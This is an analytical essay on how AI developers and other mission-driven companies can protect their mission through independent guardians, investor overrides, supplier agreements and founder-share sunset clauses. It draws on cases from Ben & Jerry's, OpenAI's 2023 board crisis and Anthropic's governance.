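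The settlement did not last. An arbitrator decided in March 2024 that Unilever had acted reasonably in rejecting the charities Mittal chose, and in November the directors sued again. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, and accused its trustees of resisting an audit. Late that year it moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

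The guardians tried to end sales in Israel, but their attempt turned a licensee whose contract would expire into an owner who can sell there indefinitely. Fried and Reiter call this harm to both investors and the guardians' own mission "double trouble". The damage to the mission looks smaller given that Zinger might well have kept renewing his licence if the board had done nothing. The directors also won money for Palestinian farmers, but they lost their seats and therefore their influence over every other cause they cared about.

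The division of powers in the 2000 agreement made this outcome more likely, because the board could announce a boycott but had no staff to carry it out. Fried and Reiter also argue that the directors exceeded their powers, because the governing documents tied them to the company's historical mission, which they described as nonpartisan. Nobody was responsible for deciding that question before both sides acted.

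### Terms and removal

Magnum could use a term limit to carry out a sudden purge partly because the original agreement did not set one. Fixed terms set at the beginning, which the company could not change alone, would have made this harder. Staggering the terms also slows capture. If five trustees serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, someone who controls all new appointments needs three annual rounds to win a majority. If all five terms end together, one round is enough. The same delay protects a faction that has already captured the trust, so long terms make most sense where someone can remove a guardian for misconduct.

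Directors can also have staggered terms. KSL reported that Anthropic will divide its board into three groups with three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists. With seven directors in groups of two, two and three, no single election could replace a majority. Staggering does not protect directors who can be dismissed mid-term, and the trust can dismiss its own appointees.

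The Ben & Jerry's rule on removal kept the owner from dismissing a guardian, but it also let five of the nine protect one another whatever they did. A better rule might let an independent arbitrator remove a guardian for dishonesty, an undisclosed conflict of interest, repeated absence or deliberately acting outside the mission. Disagreement over whether to release a model shouldn't be a ground for removal, because preventing a profitable release may be the guardian's job. The guardians also need a code of conduct that the company cannot rewrite, since otherwise a guardian could lose a seat by refusing to sign a new one.

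### Money, expertise and information

In 2022 the Ben & Jerry's directors alleged that Unilever had refused to pay them and had withheld money meant for charity. An endowment can protect guardians from this threat. A hypothetical body with five trustees paid $200,000 a year each, ten staff costing $300,000 each, and $1 million in fees for lawyers and outside tests would need $5 million a year. If it spent 4 per cent of its endowment annually, the endowment would have to be $125 million, or about 0.15 per cent of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised from the public. The company should provide the money before any dispute begins, since it is unlikely to endow a body that has just blocked its best product.

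A guardian who holds equity has a financial interest in every decision that affects the share price, whereas a salary gives her a reason to keep the job. Anthropic does not let trustees hold a financial stake in the company. A thorough rule would also cover shares in suppliers, customers and competitors, and jobs a guardian might take after leaving. Such a rule would exclude many of the few experts available. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was an early trustee at Anthropic and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. His appointment by rival companies is some evidence of his expertise, but it also shows how few candidates there are.

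Not every guardian needs to be able to train a model. Anthropic looks for trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But without technical staff of their own, even well-chosen guardians have to rely on the company's account of what a test showed. When Anthropic published its prospectus, its board's safety committee consisted of two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Narasimhan also runs the drug company Novartis, so he presumably depends heavily on others to tell him what deserves his attention.

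OpenAI's nonprofit board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward. Guardians can guard against this with a right to see internal documents, question employees without a manager present and commission their own tests before a release. They also need advance notice of important deals and lawyers they can call immediately. Ben & Jerry's directors had a contractual right to seek an injunction, but they sued only after Unilever had completed the transfer they wanted to prevent.

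### The overlap at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation has filled the company's board mostly with its own directors. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics of the company published in October, a year after the restructuring, counts eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Christiano and Zico Kolter do not. Fried and Reiter reproduce a list from OpenAI's website in December 2025 that named eight Foundation directors, and three more joined in 2026, which also gives a total of eleven. The finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July, and Christiano joined only the Foundation's board, on 9 September.

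The restructuring agreement with California's attorney general required the Foundation, within a year, to add a director who served only the nonprofit. Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also insisted that the chair of the Foundation's safety committee not sit on the company's board. Until September, Kolter was the only person who met that condition.

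OpenAI says, in a passage quoted by Fried and Reiter, that shared directors help the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success "advance together" and avoid "fragmented governance". This concern is reasonable, because directors who attend the company's meetings learn about its plans early, and Ben & Jerry's is an example of what can happen when one board makes promises that another body does not intend to keep.

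The drawback is that the Foundation can't provide much of a second opinion. If the nine shared directors approve a plan as directors of the company, the Foundation can veto it only if at least four of them change their minds and join Christiano and Kolter to form a majority of the eleven. The safety committee is a partial exception, since it can block a release without a vote of the full board. To give nonprofit-only directors a majority without removing anyone, the Foundation would have to add eight. It would be simpler to give some of the shared directors' seats on the company's board to other people.

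*OpenAI Report Card* also alleges conflicts of interest that a rule about shared seats would not catch. By its account, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras while Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras. It adds that OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. A director can disclose a stake and sit out the decision, so these interests don't show that anyone influenced a decision improperly. But if several directors have to sit out, the board needs enough members without such ties to decide properly.

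### Doing too little and doing too much

Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, letting profit come first over time because they need investors' money and employees' cooperation. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can reward managers for raising profits, but it has no comparable way to measure benefit to humanity and reward guardians for it. A guardian whom investors cannot replace may therefore impose large costs on the company without advancing the mission.

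Two of the three companies they count, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, had guardians whom investors could not remove, and governance broke down at both. At OpenAI, the breakdown was the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. Most of the directors left afterward, as did several researchers known for their concern about safety.

Two failures in two cases are very little evidence of how often such arrangements fail. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted about 21 years before it openly broke down, and the one at OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary lasted about four. That is two breakdowns in 25 years, or 8 per cent a year. If breakdowns happen at random and at a steady rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 per cent, so the true rate could be low enough for most founders to accept or high enough to make the design useless. The companies also differ a great deal, since Ben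 & Jerry's board shared power with an owner that controlled the staff, while OpenAI's board had full legal control of the business.

OpenAI's case is also ambiguous. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that its directors may have acted for reasons other than safety, and they say only that the company "may well" have become less safe afterwards. One could equally conclude that the directors had too little practical power, since their decision was reversed after staff and investors opposed it. The charge that they did too much depends partly on what would have happened if they had left Altman in place, which nobody knows.

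Fried and Reiter doubt that either breakdown would have occurred under ordinary directors chosen by people with money at stake. They are probably right, but ordinary directors would also have been less likely to put the mission ahead of profit. Their argument shows that independence from investors isn't enough, and that a designer should plan for guardians who are sincere but wrong. Investors may not be the right people to correct such guardians, since an arbitrator or an outside appointer might do it with less financial interest in the outcome. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether guardians whom investors cannot remove would be good for society.

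### Anthropic's investor override

Anthropic chose to allow that correction through an investor override. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter wrote that its full terms were not public. The available figure for the majority required is 75 per cent. A machine-generated record on the Longterm Wiki describes a vote at that threshold as one of two routes to changing the trust's provisions before November 2025. The calculation excluded the trust's own shares and non-voting preferred shares, and the other route relied on majorities of founders' and preferred stock. An automated summary is weak evidence for the terms of a contract, so anyone copying the provision should work from the charter.

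Excluding some shares from the vote can greatly reduce the stake needed to reach a 75 per cent threshold. If a company has 100 million shares and 30 million of them carry no vote, 75 per cent of the voting shares is 52.5 million. Investors who own just over half of the company could then take away its guardians' powers.

The override protects investors against wayward trustees, and it may also have helped Anthropic raise money after OpenAI's crisis. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told anxious investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. The override lets investors remove trustees who make a decision they dislike, but it does not prevent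 the decision.

The override can harm the mission even if investors never use it. Trustees who expect stockholders to reverse a costly decision may choose a weaker one, or none, so the override makes them more likely to do too little, as Fried and Reiter point out. A designer could reduce this effect by requiring investors to wait, publish their reason and obtain a finding from an independent arbitrator that the guardians had acted outside their mission. These conditions would also slow investors down when the guardians really had captured the company, so the waiting period should probably be weeks rather than years.

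Public accounts of the November 2026 listing do not show whether the override survived. The Reuters report on KSL mentions provisions that apply if the trust's special stock "goes away", but not who could end it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) says that public stockholders cannot outvote the trust. That is true of elections for its directors, but it does not rule out a separate power to change the trust itself.

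If Anthropic kept a 75 per cent threshold for overriding the trust and now counts all votes on general shareholder matters, other stockholders could not reach it without the founders, whose special share carries 50.1 per cent of those votes. The founders would need another 24.9 points, or about half of the remaining votes, and less than that from outsiders because they also own ordinary shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the special share. Four people could therefore control two-thirds of the votes needed to override the trust that oversees their company. If the threshold excludes the founders' special share, the power to override remains mainly with investors.

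## Whether the guardians can act when staff and investors object

Even guardians whom nobody can outvote may fail to carry out a decision if staff, computing suppliers or funders refuse to cooperate. OpenAI's nonprofit directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back five days later.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley). The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever and the three outsiders made up that majority. They would have been a minority on the earlier board of nine, but three other directors had resigned and had not been replaced.

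On Friday 17 November, at about noon in California, the four directors gave Altman between five and ten minutes' notice and dismissed him on a video call. OpenAI (2023) announced that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would serve as interim chief executive. The directors said they dismissed Altman because he had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with them, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied much of its computing power, at first backed the new arrangement, saying in a statement quoted by O'Brien that it remained committed to Murati and her team.

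By Saturday several investors were pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors were withdrawing from deals that would have let staff sell their shares and considering whether to value the shares at zero. The directors agreed in principle to resign but let the deadline pass.

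On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati wanted both men back, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. After dismissing Altman, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever later confirmed this in testimony described in Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*.

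On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join a new research team there and assured every OpenAI employee of a job. Nearly the whole staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By one count, higher than Fan and Nguyen's, 745 of 770 employees signed, about 97 per cent. Sutskever signed too, and apologised for his part in the dismissal.

Shear lasted two days and, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing. The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again by Wednesday 22 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by the economist Larry Summers and a new chair, the technology executive Bret Taylor. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, and Altman agreed to an investigation. The share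 sale went ahead after his return.

### What the legal power achieved

The directors' legal power under the bylaws worked as designed. They removed a chief executive within minutes, and neither Microsoft nor the employees had a vote that could reverse the decision. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three were a majority of the four remaining directors and could have refused to reinstate Altman. They also won concessions in return for giving in. D'Angelo kept his seat, Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, and lawyers examined Altman's conduct.

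The directors had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for that person. Microsoft's offer meant that employees would lose much less by leaving, because they could move together and continue the same research with the same leaders. A skilled engineer could easily have found another job in 2023, but several hundred people looking separately would have had more trouble rebuilding what they had left. Employees who stayed risked losing the share sale. Murati was working to reverse the decision she was supposed to implement, and the directors gave the staff little reason to support it. The evidence doesn't show which of these factors mattered most, but the job offer and the lack of explanation seem the most necessary to the staff revolt.

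### What inquiries and testimony have added

OpenAI (2023) explained that Taylor and Summers oversaw the selection of the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings said that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal and that the directors' public statement had described their reasons accurately. It also said that they had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and had not expected to destabilise the company. *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, an Associated Press report in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, adds that they acted within their discretion and in good faith, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Geeky Gadgets, restating the summary, lists the criticisms that the directors decided quickly, gave important stakeholders no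 notice and did not let Altman respond.

These findings come from an inquiry run by people who joined the board as part of the settlement, and OpenAI published no full report. But if the finding about safety is right and the directors weren't trying to stop a particular model, November 2023 is weaker evidence than often assumed of what would happen if guardians did try. Staff might have been more willing to accept a delay backed by an alarming test result than the unexplained firing of their chief executive.

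More details emerged in May 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had written a document for the board, 52 pages long according to Reuters, alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Yet he agreed that the process "seemed rushed", according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He avoided the internet for much of the weekend and at first did not know about Microsoft's plans. He changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise "be destroyed". Nadella testified that he never received a clear explanation for the dismissal.

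Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" (Newsday). That may explain why the directors published so little, since a pattern of many private conversations is hard to describe in a short statement. As one example, Murati said that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings" (California Insider). The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but his suit concerned OpenAI's shift towards profit, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

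Murati's example also complicates WilmerHale's distinction between trust and safety. Guardians who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a model is safe, even if no model worries them yet.

### Superstakeholders

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the staff's resistance to how startups pay people. A young company has little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays engineers, and sometimes suppliers, partly in shares. People on a fixed salary usually prefer a stable employer, but those with shares gain much more from a great success and so have a reason to prefer faster, riskier growth. These shareholders become superstakeholders when the company also cannot do without their work or equipment.

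The share sale completed in early 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Ignoring dilution, an employee's $1 million in shares at the lower valuation would have been worth about $2.8 million at the higher one, but only if the sale happened. Microsoft had a stake as both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it, and its own share price fell when news of the dismissal broke.

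According to this argument, OpenAI and Anthropic restrained shareholders but gave large financial stakes to people who could stop the company from operating. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had no ordinary shareholders to answer to, so they may also have had less warning of how staff and Microsoft would react.

This account is openly speculative, and the letter can't confirm it because nearly everyone signed, from employees with large holdings to recent hires with small ones. People also had other reasons to sign, including loyalty to Altman, alarm at a decision nobody had explained, and, according to Toner, fear of retaliation. Salaried employees might have signed for those reasons too. Sutskever's motives are especially hard to judge. He was a director and an employee with a stake that he valued at about $7 billion in 2026, but he had led the effort to dismiss Altman, which put OpenAI's value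 at risk. He says he reversed himself to save the company, and nobody can tell how much, if at all, the stake influenced him.

### Leverage without shares

Weiss focuses more on what people can withhold, such as money, computing power, or a founder's relationships and reputation, than on what they want. An existing investor's refusal to invest again can also scare off other investors, who assume it knows something bad. People can make all these threats without a board seat, and a supplier or founder can do so without owning shares.

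The two accounts differ on investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats traditional shareholders as almost no threat to these private companies, whereas Weiss considers staged funding one of the strongest means of control, particularly early on. Both can be right at different stages. Early investors have the most leverage when a startup has only a few months of cash and no other offers, and much less when several funds are competing to invest.

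The remedies also differ. If shares are the problem, a company can pay its staff and suppliers in cash. On Weiss's account, a cloud provider paid entirely in cash could still threaten to switch off the servers. It might have less reason to do so, but large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to technology or to sell more cloud computing. Neither cash payment nor a cap on profits would remove those motives.

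Weiss's example of the omitted safety feature also implies that guardians can be right to give in if the product still does some good and refusing would close the company. Only "fundamentalists", who minimise risk above all else, would resist every threat, and they would block many products that do more good than harm. By this standard, the OpenAI directors who reinstated Altman may have served their mission as well as they could once the staff had threatened to leave.

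How much guardians must concede depends on whether the other side would carry out its threat. Suppose a partner has a stake worth $10 billion, and the guardians order a delay that would reduce it to $9 billion. If the partner can only wreck the company, carrying out the threat would mean losing $10 billion to avoid losing $1 billion, so the guardians can probably ignore the threat. But if the partner can hire the staff and rebuild $9.5 billion of value inside its own business, it is better off carrying out the threat than accepting the delay. Microsoft's offers of jobs to OpenAI's staff moved OpenAI towards the second case. A designer should therefore check whether each partner could recreate the company without the guardians.

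### Finance as a bargaining position

Investors can also write their leverage into a contract. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt if the company did not restructure within two years. The nonprofit's directors could still refuse to restructure, but investors could then demand billions of dollars in repayment, and the company would have more trouble raising the next round. The 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit in control but removed the limit on investors' profits, one of the main changes investors wanted.

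By contract Google may own no more than 15 per cent of Anthropic, but this cap does not limit the influence Google could gain from money it has promised and not yet paid. In April 2026 Google committed up to another $40 billion, of which $30 billion depends on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). If any milestone concerns sales or new products, a decision to hold back a model could delay the payment.

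The roughly $895 billion of commitments that Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 create another kind of pressure. The commitments run to 2045, and Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that the company largely cannot back out of them. An earlier draft of the prospectus put the total at $518 billion, with about 80 per cent non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If Anthropic uses less of Google's computing power than it promised, it must pay the difference.

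A halt to a model would therefore cut Anthropic's income without cutting much of its computing bill, and could make some of its debt more expensive. Anthropic may issue up to $42 billion of notes to the chip company Broadcom to cover lease payments, normally at 9 per cent interest. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, the rate rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and Broadcom may then convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. If Anthropic issued the full amount, it would owe an extra $1.68 billion a year in interest, and Broadcom could receive shares worth about $49 billion for $42 billion of debt. The dilution would not affect the trust's special share, but it would give other stockholders a reason to oppose a halt.

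Despite these obligations, Anthropic could probably afford a halt of several months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, and then raised $81.3 billion from the public. Three months without any sales would cost it about $17 billion at the third-quarter rate, or 8 per cent of the combined $213 billion. After the $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year, it would have about $143 billion left for everything else. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that five of the largest deals will cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the equipment. A long halt would therefore quickly use up Anthropic's reserves, and lenders and customers might not wait.

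The contracts also offer some protection. Neither Anthropic nor Broadcom can cancel the equipment leases unless the other defaults, which makes it harder for Broadcom to punish an unwelcome decision by withdrawing the chips. The spending is also spread across suppliers. Muppidi and Huang list $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX, so none of the four receives more than about a seventh of the total. Google has more influence than its share suggests, because the equipment leased through Broadcom uses Google's chips.

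Suppliers can put pressure on a developer by selling it less than it wants. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needs. Executives will already know which decisions might upset such a supplier, so it never has to threaten the guardians.

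### Preparing for a refusal

Guardians can reduce these pressures before a dispute begins. OpenAI had three chief executives in five days partly because its directors had chosen a successor who wanted her predecessor reinstated. A board could review an emergency succession plan every year and ask the named successor whether she would serve if the guardians dismissed the chief executive. If the plan covers every senior executive, updating it need not suggest that anyone's job is at risk. The guardians still have to tell the successor their reasons shortly before they act, and she may warn the chief executive. Choosing an outsider reduces that risk, but staff are less likely to stay for a leader they have never met.

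A board should also have its reasons for a dismissal ready to publish. OpenAI's board had 52 pages of evidence and could have prepared a one-page public statement, a fuller account for the new chief executive, and a confidential briefing for its largest partners. Lawyers would have had to check all three, because a false accusation could lead to a lawsuit and specific examples might expose employees who had spoken in confidence. Publishing detailed accusations also makes a quiet compromise harder. But because the board said almost nothing, Altman's supporters were free to explain the dismissal themselves.

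Dismissal was also the most drastic step available. The directors could have started with an independent investigation and allowed Altman to respond. They could have required another executive to approve model releases, or removed him from the board while leaving him in charge of the company. The eventual settlement left him as chief executive, off the board and under investigation. A gradual approach might have achieved the same result without three directors losing their seats. However, it would have given Altman time to rally support, and employees who feared retaliation might have stopped talking. Guardians who choose this approach should secure the relevant documents before giving any warning.

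A reserve gives the guardians time to negotiate. Suppose a developer spends $200 million a month and earns $150 million, of which $100 million comes from a model the guardians want to halt. Halting it raises the monthly shortfall from $50 million to $150 million, so covering six months would require a reserve of $900 million. If the company could otherwise earn 10 per cent on that money, holding the reserve costs $90 million a year. The money should sit in an account that executives cannot draw on without the guardians' consent, since otherwise the company may have spent it by the time the guardians need it.

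Limits on equity pay would weaken the staff's financial reason to resist, but they are expensive when competitors offer shares freely. Recruits would more readily accept having some of their shares linked to safety targets, an idea in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, but this may change little. If an engineer has $3 million in shares and a halt cuts the price in half, she loses $1.5 million. Even before the fall, a fifth of her shares would be worth only $600,000, so linking that fifth to safety targets would not make up for the loss. Somebody also has to measure safety, and a harm may appear long after the usual three-year period for earning the shares.

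The same work discusses debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. This reverses OpenAI's 2024 terms, under which an investment would have become debt if the company kept its old structure. The borrowed cash could pay staff and suppliers who would otherwise demand equity, and the threat of dilution would give existing shareholders a reason to protect the mission. Lenders who will accept a low return are hard to find, and few of them could lend as much as a large AI developer needs.

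An agreement with the main suppliers could limit their power to undermine the guardians' decisions, a threat most shareholder rules don't address. A supplier could promise that for 180 days after the guardians dismiss an executive or halt a model, it will continue service at the agreed price, not treat the decision as a default, and not recruit the staff as a group. Competition law may limit the promise about recruitment, and individual employees could still leave. In return, the supplier would probably want a higher price or advance notice of major decisions, and notice would warn a possible opponent. The guardians should negotiate these terms while several suppliers still want the contract, because a company that already depends on one supplier has little bargaining power.

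## Making founders' power decline

While an AI developer is small, its founder's knowledge and her staff's loyalty are good reasons to let her decide quickly. These reasons weaken once other people can run the developer, but a founder with a majority of the votes can stay in control for as long as she likes. She can commit to giving up that power by agreeing to a sunset clause early, before she has much to lose.

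Many founders now make the opposite choice by setting up dual-class companies, in which their shares carry more votes than the public's, often ten to one. Mukunda reports in *Founder supremacy is eroding the discipline of corporate governance* that a record 41 per cent of American stock market listings in 2025 were dual class, up from less than 2 per cent in 1980. Google made the structure respectable among technology companies in 2004, when its founders told investors that markets had become too short-term. A founder who fears pressure to release an unsafe model could make the same argument for dual-class shares today, but investors would then be unable to remove her if she became the problem.

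### Four kinds of sunset clause

A date clause ends the founder's extra votes on a fixed anniversary, often of the stock market listing. Everyone can plan for the date, but nobody can know in advance whether the founder will still be the best person to lead the company then. A founder with six months of control left may also rush through a merger or a risky release that her successors would refuse. The charter can limit this by requiring the guardians' consent to such decisions in the final year of her control.

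An event clause ends the founder's extra votes when she leaves, dies, becomes incapacitated or commits serious misconduct. This ties her power to her running the company, which is the reason for granting it. The drafter must define leaving, since a founder who hands over the daily work but stays on as "senior adviser" may claim that she has not left. Even a well-drafted event clause may have no effect for decades if the founder is young and healthy.

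An ownership clause ends a founder's extra votes when her economic stake falls below a threshold. If new shares make up a fifth of the enlarged company in each funding round, a founder who starts with 22 per cent and never sells a share will fall below a 10 per cent threshold in the fourth round. She therefore has a reason to resist issuing new shares and have the company borrow instead, which could give lenders the influence investors would have had.

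The remaining kind reduces the votes on each founder-owned share in steps. If founders own a fraction *s* of the shares, with *k* votes each, and every other share has one vote, the founders hold *ks*/(*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes. They have a majority only while *k* is greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*, which is about 3.5 for founders with 22 per cent of the shares.

In the table, the founders start with 22 per cent, and their votes per share fall in three steps. The last column assumes that at each step the company also issues new one-vote shares equal to a fifth of the enlarged total.

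| Votes per founder's share | Founders' votes if the company issues no shares | Founders' votes with a funding round at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Five | 58.5% | 51.6% |
| Three | 45.8% | 33.0% |
| One | 22.0% | 11.3% |

If the company issues new shares, the founders barely keep their majority at five votes per share, so a designer who ignores future fundraising will end founder control earlier than intended. Without new shares, the founders may keep control even after they lose their majority, because many small shareholders never vote. Founders with 45.8 per cent of the votes still win any contested vote in which the other shareholders cast fewer than about 85 per cent of theirs.

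Reducing the founders' votes gradually avoids the sudden change that the other clauses produce, and gives the board some practice at disagreeing with them while they are still there to help. But a fall from 74 to 59 per cent leaves the founders able to win every ordinary vote. The step that removes their majority matters most, and the guardians should know roughly when it will come.

### What happens as dual-class companies age

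In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), the legal scholars Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that the benefits of founder control tend to shrink after a company goes public and the costs tend to grow. The founder's skills may no longer suit the business, and she often sells shares, so she bears less of the cost of her own mistakes. They propose that the founder's extra votes should end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them.

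They also explain why founders will not usually give up control voluntarily when it becomes harmful. Suppose ending a founder's control would raise the value of a $100 billion company by $5 billion, and control is worth $1 billion to her. If she owns 22 per cent of the company, she gains $1.1 billion and should agree. If she has sold down to 10 per cent, she gains only $500 million and should refuse. As she sells shares, she therefore has more reason to block the change, even though it would add just as much value to the company.

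Studies of share prices broadly support the claim that founder control becomes less valuable to investors as a company ages. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) compared American dual-class companies with similar companies that gave every share one vote. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly at listing, but the difference disappeared within roughly six to nine years. Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the American securities regulator, presented an analysis of 157 dual-class listings in his 2018 speech *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders could keep control forever traded at a significant discount to those with sunset clauses.

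Neither result proves that sunset clauses raise a company's value. Founders who agree to one may be more confident or more willing to listen, so their companies might have done better anyway. Companies also vary widely around the average, and a date that suits most of them could remove an exceptional founder at the worst time.

Defenders of founder control give that variation more weight. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), Goshen and Hamdani argue that a founder may see value in a plan that she cannot prove to investors, and that she needs secure control to carry it out. In *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), Fisch and Davidoff Solomon accept limits on founder control but consider fixed dates arbitrary. They prefer clauses triggered by events such as the founder's departure or a large fall in her stake. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over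 the future*, concedes that conventional governance also has a poor record, since most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper. Mukunda replies that Steve Jobs, perhaps the greatest technology founder, never needed special protection at Apple.

These studies measure what shares are worth to investors, which is a larger difficulty for an AI developer. If a founder delayed a profitable model for a year because it was dangerous, the share price would probably fall, and the delay would count as a cost of founder control. If she released it too early and outsiders bore the harm, the price might rise. The research is therefore good evidence that founders' judgment and incentives get worse with time, but weak evidence that their successors would protect the mission better.

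Founder control can also hurt people outside a company. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, controls the company through extra votes. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times. With equal votes, those shareholders would at least have had a chance of winning, though other investors might also have rejected their proposals as long as user growth was making money.

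### How founders prolong control

Founders can sell shares without losing votes if those shares are non-voting. On 21 October 2026 Meta announced that it would give its shareholders a new class of non-voting shares as a dividend, doubling the number of shares. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare had proposed the same kind of dividend, and stockholders sued both companies in Delaware.

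A founder would want this dividend because it lets her sell shares without losing votes. In the earlier example, she owns 22 of the company's 100 shares and, because hers carry ten votes each, has 73.8 per cent of the votes. The dividend gives her 22 non-voting shares and the other owners 78. If she sells all 22 of her new shares, her economic stake falls from 22 to 11 per cent, but she still has 73.8 per cent of the votes.

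Whether an ownership clause would end the founder's extra votes depends on which shares it counts. If the clause ends them when she owns less than 15 per cent of all shares, it would take effect, because she now owns 22 of 200, or 11 per cent. If it counts only voting shares, she still owns 22 of 100, or 22 per cent, and keeps her extra votes. The drafter should count every share with a claim on the company's value, but leave out any whose price risk the founder has passed to someone else through a loan or a hedge.

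The Legal 500 expects Meta's case to end differently from Cloudflare's, because Zuckerberg's votes were already in the charter, whereas Cloudflare's founders tried to add control seven years after listing. It advises founders to settle control before selling the first public share and to let the price reflect it. A sunset clause is also easier to get before a listing, when founders need money from investors who can still refuse to buy. Afterwards, those investors can only sell their shares to somebody else, which doesn't change the founders' votes.

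### Anthropic's founders' share

The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus gave its founders no special share. According to The Legal 500, a later draft added Class F, a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on everything put to stockholders generally and no claim on profits. Founder LLC holds the share, and its members are the seven people Anthropic recognises as co-founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked there since January 2021, is not a member.

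Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, regardless of shareholding. A majority normally decides, though some decisions need more. If no majority agrees, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the votes of the Class A shares, the ordinary stock that the public can buy. Dario Amodei cannot control the share alone, but he and his sister need only two of the other five founders for a majority.

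The trust still elects four of the seven directors. Class F and Class A holders together elect the other three, who include both Amodeis, and the founders can fill those seats regardless of how public shareholders vote. The founders can also defeat shareholder proposals, reject an unwanted merger, and block any charter change that requires stockholder approval.

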